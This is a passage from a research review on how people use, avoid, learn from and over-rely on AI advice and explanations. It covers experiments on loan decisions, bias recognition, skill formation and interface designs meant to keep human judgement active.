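But many participants preferred not to see the AI's explanation. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which covers the December 2025 version of the study, reports that about 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see the scores, but in the 2026 results they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

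A loan officer who thinks of herself as fair, but who earns a bonus if the loan is repaid, may prefer not to see the AI's explanation. If she opens it and learns that the AI marked a borrower down for being a woman, she can override the AI and risk her bonus, or accept its advice and know that she has profited from discrimination. If she leaves the explanation closed and accepts the advice, the borrower still loses the loan, but the officer can tell herself that she was only following a risk score. Economists use the term "moral wiggle room" for uncertainty that lets people act in their own interest without feeling that they have done wrong.

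Free information can make people worse off if it changes how they feel about their choice. In ordinary decision theory this cannot happen, because people can always ignore the information. Suppose the officer values the expected bonus at 1 and would pay 3 to avoid knowingly discriminating. If she leaves the explanation unopened, she accepts the advice and gains 1. If she opens it and finds discrimination, accepting would leave her at 1 - 3, or -2, so she overrides and gains nothing, which is worse than if she had not looked. An officer with a fixed bonus loses no money by overriding, so she has less reason to avoid the explanation.

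Chan also tested whether people simply disliked reading explanations. For some participants, he replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. The difference in avoidance between the two kinds of bonus almost disappeared. It also shrank when he described the explanation as purely financial. Participants therefore seem to have avoided evidence of discrimination in particular. This is consistent with wanting to protect their self-image, but that motive is inferred from their choices. They may also have worried about what the researcher would think of them.

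In a further stage, participants could pay one cent to take a dollar from the bonus of someone else who had made a selfish decision. They took an average of 13.3% of earnings from people who had accepted a biased recommendation when their own bonus depended on repayment. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the AI. Choosing not to see an explanation may therefore protect a person's self-image better than their reputation.

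Choosing not to know something sometimes improves a judgement. *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance* (Fath, Zhang and Larrick, 2025) reviews cases in which evaluators avoid irrelevant or potentially biasing information about the people they assess. A loan officer who hides applicants' names while reading their accounts protects her judgement from her own prejudice. But if the AI used gender to make its recommendation, hiding gender from the officer does not remove that bias and only makes it harder for her to notice.

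### Explanations that people undervalue

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and money, and participants still made poor choices about explanations. They had to predict whether a past borrower with a two-year gap in employment had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. They said how much they would pay for an explanation revealing whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate, and could revise their offers.

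The explanation should have become more valuable at that point, because a participant who knew about the certificate could discount the AI's warning if the gap had caused the label, but not if something else had. Instead, participants' offers fell by 25.6%.

The mistake is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose half of such labels are due to the gap and half to other problems. Borrowers labelled because of the gap repay 80% of the time if they spent it studying, while those labelled for other problems repay 30% of the time. A participant who knows about the certificate but not the reason for the label estimates a 55% chance of repayment, so they predict repayment and are right 55% of the time. With the explanation, the same participant predicts repayment when the label is due to the gap and default otherwise, and is right 75% of the time. A participant who doesn't know about the certificate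 might predict default whatever the explanation says, in which case the explanation doesn't improve their accuracy.

Working this out requires contingent reasoning, or thinking through what one would do after each possible answer. Participants may instead have felt that the free information had already told them enough. When Chan guided them through the reasoning, their offers rose by 23.7%. No one's self-image was at stake in this task, so a bank can't assume that officers who ignore explanations have something to hide. They may not have realised that an explanation would help them use what they already know.

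### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

An algorithm that learns from a person's decisions can also learn that person's biases. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) tested whether people recognise these biases more easily in the algorithm than in themselves.

Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first of nine experiments, which involved more than 6,000 people in total. Participants rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb listings, each showing a star rating and a distinctively African American or white host name. The researchers then told them how a host's race can affect such ratings, showed them a set of ratings, and asked them to score from 1 to 7 how likely it was that bias had influenced those ratings. Some participants saw their own ratings under their own name. Others saw their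 own ratings labelled as coming from an algorithm or another person, and a further group saw the output of a real algorithm trained on their ratings.

Participants saw more bias in ratings they believed came from an algorithm or another person than in their own, even when the ratings were identical. In other experiments, the researchers got similar results for gender, age and attractiveness. The difference remained when participants could earn a bonus for matching the judgement of someone else who had seen the same ratings. It also remained among members of the group that the bias would harm.

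If people see different amounts of bias in identical ratings, at least one of their judgements must be wrong. In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge explains that people judge their own decisions on different evidence from those of an algorithm or another person. For their own decisions, they search their memory for prejudiced thoughts, find none and conclude that they were fair. They can't do this for an algorithm or another person, so they look at the pattern of decisions. A loan officer may remember judging every applicant on their accounts, although her file shows that she refused twice as many women as men with similar accounts.

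The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. The participants most prone to it also saw the most additional bias in the algorithm compared with themselves. Morewedge adds a second explanation, that people find bias in an algorithm less threatening because they can blame the algorithm. Consistent with this, participants were more willing to see the influence of race in an algorithm's ratings than in their own. They saw the influence of star ratings, which few people mind admitting, equally in both.

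These experiments directly measured how biased people think their own decisions are, which is one part of self-image. The idea that people are motivated to avoid a threat to their self-image is more of an inference, because people with no wish to flatter themselves would also miss biases that they could not find by searching their memories.

In the final experiment, participants could correct their own ratings, which the researchers attributed either to them or to an algorithm. Participants were more likely to correct ratings that they thought came from an algorithm, and the corrections made the ratings less biased. They did not simply overcorrect out of suspicion of algorithms. But because they were correcting ratings they had already made, the experiment does not establish that they would treat the next host more fairly.

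A lender could use the same method by training a small model on each officer's past decisions and showing the officer how it treats men and women. The officer would be more likely to notice a bias in the model's decisions than in a list of her own. But she might conclude that only the model is biased, and then she would correct its output and keep making her own decisions as before.

### Moving towards a wrong score

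People may also change their behaviour when they learn what an AI has recommended about them. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, ran an experiment with five conditions that tested how people respond to learning that an algorithm has scored them and that someone used the score in a decision about them. People's behaviour moved towards their scores even when the scores were badly wrong, so the predictions partly came true.

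Bauer and Gill illustrate this with a new employee who learns that an algorithm predicted poor performance and that the manager knew this. They propose that the news could lower the employee's effort in two ways. One is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. The employee takes the low score as a first indication of the standard the firm expects. The other is moral wiggle room. Because the manager hired the employee despite the low score, the employee can decide that the manager is content with mediocre work and feel less guilty about doing it.

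When the decision maker overrode the score, people still moved towards it if it came from an algorithm, but not if it came from a human expert. Bauer and Gill attribute this to different beliefs about the reasons for the override. For example, an employee might think that a manager who rejected a colleague's negative assessment of them had faith in them, but that a manager who rejected an algorithm's negative assessment just distrusted algorithms.

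If a manager rightly overrides a low score, but the employee later learns the score and works less hard, the algorithm could look right in the firm's records. A firm that judges overrides by their outcomes would therefore need to know which employees had learned their scores.

Bauer and Gill measured what participants believed others expected of them, which is different from self-image. An employee can slack off because the boss seems to expect little and still think of themselves as talented. Self-image is relevant only indirectly, through the idea that people interpret the manager's decision in whatever way lets them feel better about their own behaviour.

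### Advisers who feel insulted

Professionals can also take it personally when someone else turns to AI. Monash University's *Revealed* describes research by Gerri Spassova and colleagues on financial and travel advisers whose clients seek a second opinion. In one study, participants imagined working for a travel agency and spending an hour advising a client, who then booked the trip elsewhere. Half learned that the client had booked through another travel agent, and half through an AI one. In the scenario, the client came back a few months later to plan a new trip.

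Participants were less willing to spend time with the client who had used the AI, even though they had lost the booking in both cases, so the lost sale can't explain the difference. The researchers found that advisers took offence at being grouped with an AI, which they considered far inferior to themselves. Advisers were less motivated even when the client had used AI only for background information, and clients who consulted AI could also seem less competent and less warm.

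The advisers' offence suggests that their sense of their own worth was involved, but offence is a reaction to perceived disrespect, not a measure of self-image. An adviser can feel insulted because they still think as well of themselves as before. Spassova suspects that better AI may threaten professionals' self-regard more seriously by making them question what they contribute, though she calls this speculation. The travel-agency study asked people what they would do in an imagined situation, and an adviser who needs the commission might behave differently.

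Spassova thinks that, for now, clients would do better not to tell their advisers they have consulted AI, especially early in the relationship. Keeping quiet avoids offending the adviser, but clients also lose the chance to ask the adviser whether the AI was right.

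## What people learn from explained advice

People can make better decisions with an AI's help without learning anything from it. In the experiment with the strongest evidence of learning, people gained more skill from explanations that addressed the mistake they were likely to make. Other experiments suggest that people can also learn to make the same mistakes as an AI, with or without explanations.

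Researchers test for learning by taking the AI away and giving people new cases. If a loan officer gets 70% of decisions right on her own, 85% with a model and 72% after the model is removed, learning accounts for at most 2 percentage points of improvement. Even that gain could come from practice, so a good experiment also includes people who never had the AI. People may also learn more about themselves than about the task. In von Zahn and colleagues' study, estate agents got better at delegating but not measurably better at pricing.

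People's performance with AI is a poor measure of how well they will do without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people's scores while using AI overstated how well they later did alone. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. However, people chose whether to ask, so the slower solvers may have asked more often.

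### Asking for answers or for explanations

Other researchers have given people access to an AI at random and then tested everyone without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, describes trials with conflicting results:

| Trial | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin (2026), software engineers learning a new programming library | Scores on a later quiz 17% lower, with no significant saving of time |
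| Contractor and Reyes (2026), 211 people who took a supervised test | Unaided scores 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain still there a week later |
| A set of 2026 trials with 1,222 people in total | Better performance with the AI, but unaided scores about 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| A 2025 trial of essay writing with 117 people | Better essays, with no detectable difference in knowledge gained |

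How people used the AI may account for some of the conflict. Shen and Tamkin coded recordings of the engineers' screens and found that those who engaged with the material while using the AI tended to keep their learning, but those who delegated the work to it tended not to. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, the gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

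These comparisons all agree, but they are weaker evidence than the trials' main results because the researchers randomised only access to the AI and let people choose how to use it. A struggling engineer may be more likely to ask for finished code, and would probably have scored badly on the quiz anyway. To test whether asking for explanations causes more learning, an experimenter would have to assign some people to get explanations and others to get answers.

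Records of practice outside the laboratory raise the same difficulty. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website for programming practice and contests that enforces no limit on AI use. One pattern in users' practice records was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the rosters of two elite programming competitions. The study interprets this as selection, with contests that prohibit AI admitting people who used it to supplement practice and screening out those who used it to replace practice. Two programmers could therefore produce equally good work with AI but differ greatly in what they can do without it.

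### Explaining only the difference

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different kinds of explanation in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They started from an earlier finding by Gajos and Mamykina that AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decisions, even when the explanations contained facts worth learning.

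Buçinca and colleagues blame this partly on one-sided explanations, which list only the reasons for the AI's choice. A person who had something else in mind wants to know why the AI's choice is better than theirs. A contrastive explanation answers that question, but the system first has to know what the person would have chosen. It could ask, but people tend to dislike getting advice after they have committed to a choice, so the researchers had the system predict the person's choice instead.

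In their task, people picked the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional character. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. The system produces its explanation in four steps:

1. A task model scores each exercise on its intensity and on how well it fits Natalie's goals and preferences, then recommends the one with the highest total. The researchers set the importance of each factor using an exercise scientist's rankings. For Natalie, the model recommends pilates.
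2. A second model uses the same factors, but with weights estimated from the choices of ordinary people. It predicts the likeliest choice other than the AI's, which for Natalie is resistance training.
3. The system compares the two exercises factor by factor and keeps only the factors on which they differ.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turns those differences into sentences and adds any missing general knowledge, such as that pilates lengthens muscles.

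The comparison in the third step is

difference on a factor = expert's weight × (fit of the AI's choice - fit of the predicted human choice)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that flexibility has a weight of 3, and that pilates fits this goal perfectly (1) and resistance training not at all (0). The weighted difference is 3 in favour of pilates. If muscle building has a weight of 2, and pilates scores 0.5 and resistance training 1, the weighted difference is 1 in favour of resistance training. Both exercises suit someone who likes to be indoors, so that difference is 0 and the explanation leaves it out. Natalie's explanation was that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided version also covered intensity, group classes and indoor exercise.

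The analysis covered 628 US adults. Each person chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 more under one of five conditions, then for another five without help. The AI was right about 71% of the time, while people on their own were right about 30% of the time. The table gives each group's score on the last five characters, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Condition | Right afterwards, without AI | Wrong recommendations followed |
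|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | - |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw contrasts with a predicted answer did significantly better afterwards than people who saw one-sided explanations. The difference was 8 percentage points (0.35 standard deviations), or 0.4 questions on a five-question test. Accuracy while using the AI was not clearly lower with the contrasts (56%) than with one-sided explanations (58%). People without AI were right 31% of the time at that stage.

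It is less certain that predicting people's mistakes made the difference. The predicted contrast beat the random one by 6 points, a marginally significant difference. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen exercise usually met some of the character's needs, so the comparison was still worth reading. They also used the same prediction for everyone, although people's choices varied widely, and they expect a model fitted to each person to work better. It is also possible that comparing any two reasonable options helps people learn.

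The comparison with no AI needs some caution, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI but describe no such rule for the group without it. Excluding low scorers from only some groups would make those groups look better. This problem matters less for comparisons between kinds of explanation.

People who saw contrastive explanations followed wrong recommendations about as often as everyone else. The contrast could hardly have helped them in this experiment, because the researchers designed the AI's wrong recommendations to match the exercise that people were most likely to choose by mistake. The explanation then compared that exercise with an even less suitable one, which gave people who would have made the mistake anyway a reason to make it.

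Across the groups with AI, people's feelings of competence did not correlate with how much they learned. Those who had to answer first learned about as much as those who saw a predicted contrast, but felt less competent and less free to make their own choice. The predicted contrasts worked better for people inclined to consider opposing views (52% correct afterwards) than for those less inclined to (42%).

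These results come from a single session with paid online volunteers, so it is unknown whether the gain lasts or whether professionals would learn the same way. Buçinca and colleagues expect the method to help most when there are many options. If a loan officer can only approve or refuse, the alternative to the AI's choice is obvious. A contrast would add more when she sets the amount, interest rate and term.

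### Wrong explanations for right advice

People who learn from an AI's explanations could also learn mistakes from them. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with an AI whose advice was always right but whose explanations were sometimes wrong. They call the expected harm a misinformation effect, after the finding in psychology that false information received after an event can distort people's memory of it.

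Their 160 participants sorted photographs of buildings into three styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Participants first read a description of each style and classified six buildings alone. They then classified 12 with one of four kinds of help, and a final six alone. GPT-4o generated the explanations. The wrong ones presented features visible in the photograph as typical of the wrong style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness.

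| Help | Right before | Right with help | Right afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 61% | 51% | 57% |
| Advice only | 52% | 88% | 65% | 62% |
| Advice with right explanations | 59% | 93% | 73% | 60% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 52% | 86% | 63% | 55% |

While they had the AI's help, participants who saw wrong explanations overrode correct advice more often than participants who saw correct explanations, and were significantly less accurate.

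The evidence that the harm persisted is weaker than the paper's title and summary suggest. Afterwards, participants who had seen wrong explanations classified 9 percentage points fewer buildings correctly than those who had seen right ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The group with right explanations had also started about 7 points ahead. From the first test to the last, it improved by 13.7 points and the group with wrong explanations improved by 11.2. With 40 people in each group and six buildings in each test, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

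Spitzer and colleagues also note that accuracy fell sharply when the AI was withdrawn. It fell most in the group with wrong explanations, but almost as much among people who had seen no explanations. People who had been following an always-right adviser would do worse without it even if they had forgotten nothing.

The descriptions of the styles are better evidence of lasting confusion. Participants who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower than those who had seen the advice alone, though not significantly lower than either of the other groups. People may have learned to recognise the styles from 12 correctly labelled photographs while also learning wrong ideas about what defines them. A trainee loan officer could similarly learn from a good model which applicants to refuse, but learn the wrong reasons for refusing them. She might then misjudge an unusual applicant or give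 a customer the wrong reasons for a refusal.

Participants in this experiment could reopen the correct descriptions of the styles at any time during the main task, which may have protected them. Someone who asks a chatbot because they know nothing about a subject often has no such reference.

### Which facts people count

Explanations can also change how much weight people give to each fact. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this in *Expl(AI)ned* with 607 lay people playing an investment game and 153 property professionals estimating apartment listing prices. An earlier version of the paper (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) describes the investment game in detail.

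Each player had 10 units of money to keep or to invest with a stranger. An investment returned 20 units if the stranger repaid it and nothing otherwise. Players saw ten facts about each stranger, such as gender, patience, competitiveness and agreeableness (roughly, how warm and considerate the person is). They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with predictions from an AI that was right about 70% of the time, and then decided again about the first ten strangers without the AI. About half the players also saw coloured bars showing how much each fact had counted for or against repayment in the AI's prediction. Players got no results until the end of the experiment, so they could not learn from experience which facts mattered.

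The bars showed that competitiveness counted most, followed by patience and gender. While the bars were visible, all three facts influenced players' decisions more than they did for players who saw only the predictions. For example, each extra standard deviation of competitiveness reduced the chance of an investment by 7.9 percentage points more than it did for players who saw only the predictions. Agreeableness, which the bars showed to be unimportant, had less influence. Players who saw the bars also overrode the prediction more often (27.8% of the time, compared with 22.6%), though both groups thought the AI was about equally accurate.

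Some of these changes lasted after the AI stopped giving advice. Competitiveness, patience and gender kept part of their added influence. Agreeableness, which had been one of the most influential facts at the start, returned to its old importance. Players had followed the AI on agreeableness while it was advising them, then went back to their own view.

Bauer and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and discount evidence against them. On this account, players already thought competitive and impatient people were bad risks and accepted the AI's support for that idea, but would not give up their strong belief that agreeable people were good risks.

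The results also fit a less biased way of learning. Someone with good grounds for a belief should not abandon it because a model that is wrong 30% of the time gives it little weight. Players also started with a weaker view about openness, and they gave openness less weight after the AI marked it as unimportant. They may therefore have resisted changing strong beliefs, whether or not the new evidence supported those beliefs. An experimenter could separate these accounts by showing people explanations that support or contradict beliefs of equal strength.

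Only players who thought the AI was right at least 75% of the time changed their weights much in the longer term, and even they went back to relying on agreeableness. People who trust a system more may therefore be more willing to learn from it, regardless of whether what they learn is good. In this game, players became more reluctant to invest with men. A bank whose model used gender could strengthen its officers' stereotypes by showing them how the model worked.

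The 2023 paper reports that misconceptions can persist and even accumulate, and that people carry their changed beliefs into related decisions. Bauer and colleagues illustrate the risk with a loan officer who learns that a model uses people's smartphone charging habits to assess their creditworthiness. He might then judge his daughter's new boyfriend by how he charges his phone.

### Copying an AI's mistakes

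Bauer and colleagues describe explanations as the critical factor that lets AI systems change how people interpret information. But people can also learn an AI's tendencies from its recommendations alone. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants in three experiments learned a mistake from an AI that gave no reasons.

Participants played doctors who had to detect a fictional disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For some participants, a sample with more dark cells than light meant disease, and for others it meant health. They practised until they could apply the rule, then classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendations and 25 without. The AI classified every sample correctly except those with one particular mix of cells, such as 60% dark and 40% light, which it always got wrong.

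The third experiment had 243 participants. Some read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and one group had no AI at any stage.

| Group | Errors on the 60/40 samples, first stage | Errors on the 60/40 samples, second stage (no AI) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI, with warning | 4% | 6% |

People without the AI hardly ever got these samples wrong, so the task was not too hard. People who had worked with the AI and read no warning still made four times as many errors after it was removed. Both groups that had used the AI were also more likely to extend its mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where neither answer was right.

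More than 80% of each group with AI said afterwards that they had noticed it making mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at 19% to 20%, close to the true 17%. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not stop them from copying it. To avoid copying its mistakes, they would have had to notice which samples it got wrong and trust their own judgement.

The warning seems to have helped, but the size of its effect varied between experiments. In the second experiment, with 198 people, those who read it made significantly fewer errors on such samples across the whole task. After the AI was removed, they got about 14% wrong, compared with about 28% for unwarned people. In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while people had the AI. Afterwards, unwarned people did significantly worse than the group without AI, while warned people did not, which Vicente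 and Matute take as evidence that the warning protected people. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment alone does not establish that the warning worked.

The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of stating the AI's accuracy. Students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong got 13% of the affected samples wrong while they had the AI. The figure was 20% for students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for students who read neither statement. In the later part of this stage, students who read about errors did significantly better than those who read neither statement. The two wordings did not differ significantly, so the evidence for stating an error rate instead of an accuracy rate is only suggestive.

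The difference between these tasks could explain why explanations mattered in the investment game but were unnecessary here. The AI's mistakes were all on samples that looked alike, so people could learn the pattern from the recommendations alone. Players in the investment game saw ten facts about each stranger and could hardly tell from a bare prediction which facts had affected it. Explanations may therefore affect learning most, for better or worse, when an AI's logic is hard to guess from its answers.

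### Advice that people never get to check

People could correct what they have wrongly learned if they found out which recommendations were right, but in many jobs they find out about only some of them. If a doctor decides against a biopsy that an AI recommended, nobody examines the tissue, and the doctor may never learn whether the AI was right.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of someone who supervises a machine over many cases. The decision maker starts out unsure whether the machine is better than they are, and updates this belief after seeing whether its recommendation was correct. But they see this only when they act, for instance by doing a biopsy, which de Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias. Because the stakes are high, the decision maker tries to make the best choice in each case and does not act just to test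 the machine.

Under some conditions, the decision maker in the model never reaches a conclusion about whether the machine is better, however many cases they see. They keep overruling it regularly but never dismiss it altogether. They can also end up wrongly believing that the machine is better. People who often override a machine therefore don't necessarily dislike algorithms, and may instead lack the evidence to judge whether the machine is better.

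Missing feedback can also distort people's view of themselves. Suppose a loan officer and a model disagree about 60 applicants:

| Disagreement | Applicants | Officer right | Does the officer find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would approve, officer refuses | 40 | 10 | No |
| Model would refuse, officer approves | 20 | 12 | Yes |

The officer sees the results of only the 20 loans she approved. She was right about 12 of them, so she concludes that she beats the model 60% of the time when they disagree. Across all 60 applicants she was right 22 times, or 37%. She never sees that 30 of the people she refused would have repaid. Angelova and colleagues needed special statistical methods to deal with the same kind of missing outcomes when they scored bail judges, and a judge looking back on past cases has no such methods.

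People can learn from the outcome of a decision only if they act, whether or not they override the model. A loan officer who approves a loan against the model's advice will find out which of them was right. If she agrees with the model to refuse a loan, she won't find out whether the borrower would have repaid, so neither her judgement nor the model's is tested.

De Véricourt and Gurkan show theoretically that someone who updates their beliefs sensibly can fail to learn, but they don't measure how often this happens in hospitals or banks. In Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, Gurkan recommends learning from machines constantly instead of selectively. For a lender, that would mean approving some loans its officers would rather refuse, and accepting the losses when those borrowers default.

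## Designs and legal rules meant to keep human judgement active

People who accept every recommendation can't catch an AI's mistakes, so designers have tried to keep them thinking by changing what they see and when. Several designs reduced over-reliance in experiments, but some also made people reject more correct advice, and few improved accuracy. European law nonetheless requires people to oversee many AI systems, which assumes they can do it well.

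### What each design asks of people

| Design | What the person sees first | What they must do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The case alone | Record an answer before seeing the advice | Time, and attachment to a first answer |
| Forced wait | The case, with or without the advice | Wait before seeing the advice or deciding | A delay in every case |
| Advice on request | The case alone | Ask for the advice if they want it | Missing right advice they didn't ask for |
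| Evidence without a recommendation | Evidence for and against each option | Weigh it and reach their own answer | More time and effort |
| Selective advice | Advice in some cases only | Decide alone in the others | Less help for people who need it |
| Trust-adapted explanation | Advice, sometimes with reasons for or against it | Report their trust regularly, and read the reasons | Extra questions and reading |

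Under an answer-first rule, the Chinese lender would hide the model's report until the officer had met the shop owner and recorded a decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first three designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using choices about nutrition. They called the designs cognitive forcing functions because each gives people a reason to think before accepting an answer. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and its explanation at once. But Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that the published results combine the designs, so it is hard to tell how well advice on request worked by itself.

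### Asking for advice, or answering first

Kokje and colleagues ran three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. A face-recognition model classified 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict immediately for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They asked for it only 26.5% of the time. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two halves. People who didn't ask avoided being misled when the AI was wrong, but they also lost its help when it was right. People who did ask tended to follow whatever it recommended.

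In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but could ask for a score showing how similar the AI found the two faces. Those who asked followed the verdict less often than those who saw the score automatically. People seem to have asked for a verdict when they were unsure, but for a score when they already doubted the verdict. The extra doubt made them less accurate when the AI was right, and did not make them more accurate by a statistically significant amount when it was wrong.

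The third experiment combined answering first with selective advice. Its 86 participants judged some pairs alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They switched to the AI's right answers 59% of the time (RAIR) and kept their own right answers 84% of the time (RSR).

| Share of all decisions | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, final answer wrong | 5.58% | 4.01% |
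| AI wrong, final answer also wrong | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| All wrong answers | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In this experiment, however, the final decisions showed less under-reliance and more shared mistakes. The 2.82% combines 0.90% in which people gave up a right answer and 1.92% in which they made the AI's mistake on their own, so its verdict never appeared. Comparing only the 0.90% with the 2.12% would make the design look better than it was, because some people who saw the verdict at once would also have made the same mistake alone.

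The difference in overall accuracy was not significant, and each person saw only about three wrong verdicts under each design. In the reanalysis by Schoeffer and colleagues, answering first lowered accuracy, which is another reason not to expect a reliable gain.

### Changing how a language model words its advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared ways of making people more careful with a language model. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, so the experiment can't show the effect of answering first. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

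One group saw ordinary advice with a short explanation. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with highlights where the model had been less certain of its wording. For the logic questions, a fourth group read an argument that supported an answer without naming it, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

The table covers the logic questions on which the participant and the model initially disagreed. The last column uses a wider version of RSR, which also counts cases where the two gave different wrong answers.

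| Advice | Switched to a right answer | Resisted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Argument without a stated answer | 58% | 63% |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people accept right advice less often, though neither drop was statistically significant. Only the reminder showed no sign of this trade-off. It significantly raised the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. But the p-value was 0.04, the study did not correct for its many comparisons, and no version significantly changed accuracy.

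The reminder brought no similar improvement on the bean jars. In that task, the fourth group had to do the last step of the model's calculation themselves. If any movement towards the advice counts as relying on it, they relied on helpful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for the ordinary version, and resisted unhelpful advice 43% of the time, compared with 15%. Doing the last step themselves clearly reduced over-reliance by increasing under-reliance, and it took people much longer.

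Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a reminder that appears every time. They also found that, on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the model than after a right one. A person who has just been misled may therefore feel little need to check the next answer.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller argued in 2023 that decision aids should stop recommending answers and instead help people examine the evidence for and against each possibility. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller tested a version of this idea with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. Some had no AI, some saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence and its ambiguities without a recommendation.

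The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell real cases from false ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before answering yes (threshold):

sensitivity = Z(hit rate) - Z(false alarm rate)

threshold = -½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real cases that a person identifies, and the false alarm rate is the share of false cases they mistake for real ones. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about -1.

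Suppose two forensic analysts each assess equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects. The first flags 84% of the guilty and 50% of the innocent, which gives a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of -0.5. The second flags 50% of the guilty and 16% of the innocent, which gives the same sensitivity but a threshold of 0.5. Both are right 67% of the time, but the first accuses many more innocent people and the second lets many more guilty people go.

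Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy or sensitivity between their groups. Compared with having no AI, a bare recommendation lowered people's thresholds by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered them by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation lowered them by 0.09, which was not statistically significant, but it took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation.

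Benk and Miller call the shift caused by recommendations a hidden bias and favour designs that keep people's standards of evidence stable. But a stable standard can still be wrong, and the threshold without AI was 1.16, which is very cautious. If themes are present as often as they are absent, and both kinds of error are equally serious, the best threshold is 0. In that case, people who saw recommendations moved in the right direction, while those who explored the evidence stayed closer to their original mistake.

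Evidence-first systems can therefore introduce new errors. Benk and Miller acknowledge that a strict threshold for proof can delay critical interventions. A person who must form a theory before examining the evidence may also look mainly for support for it. If a designer leaves out an important fact, the person has no recommendation to suggest that something is missing. The experiment did not test these last two risks, but it did show that removing the recommendation changed the balance of errors without reducing their number.

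### Withholding some of the advice

An AI that abstains gives no advice in some cases, ideally those where its advice would be poor. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstaining affects people's response to the advice they do get. They analysed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants always gave their own answer before the AI advised or abstained, and they never learned whether they were right.

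The AI advised one group on every decision and the other group on all but two. The researchers told the second group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they chose the two decisions at random. Everyone then received advice on the last two decisions.

| Share who switched to the AI's answer | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
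| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

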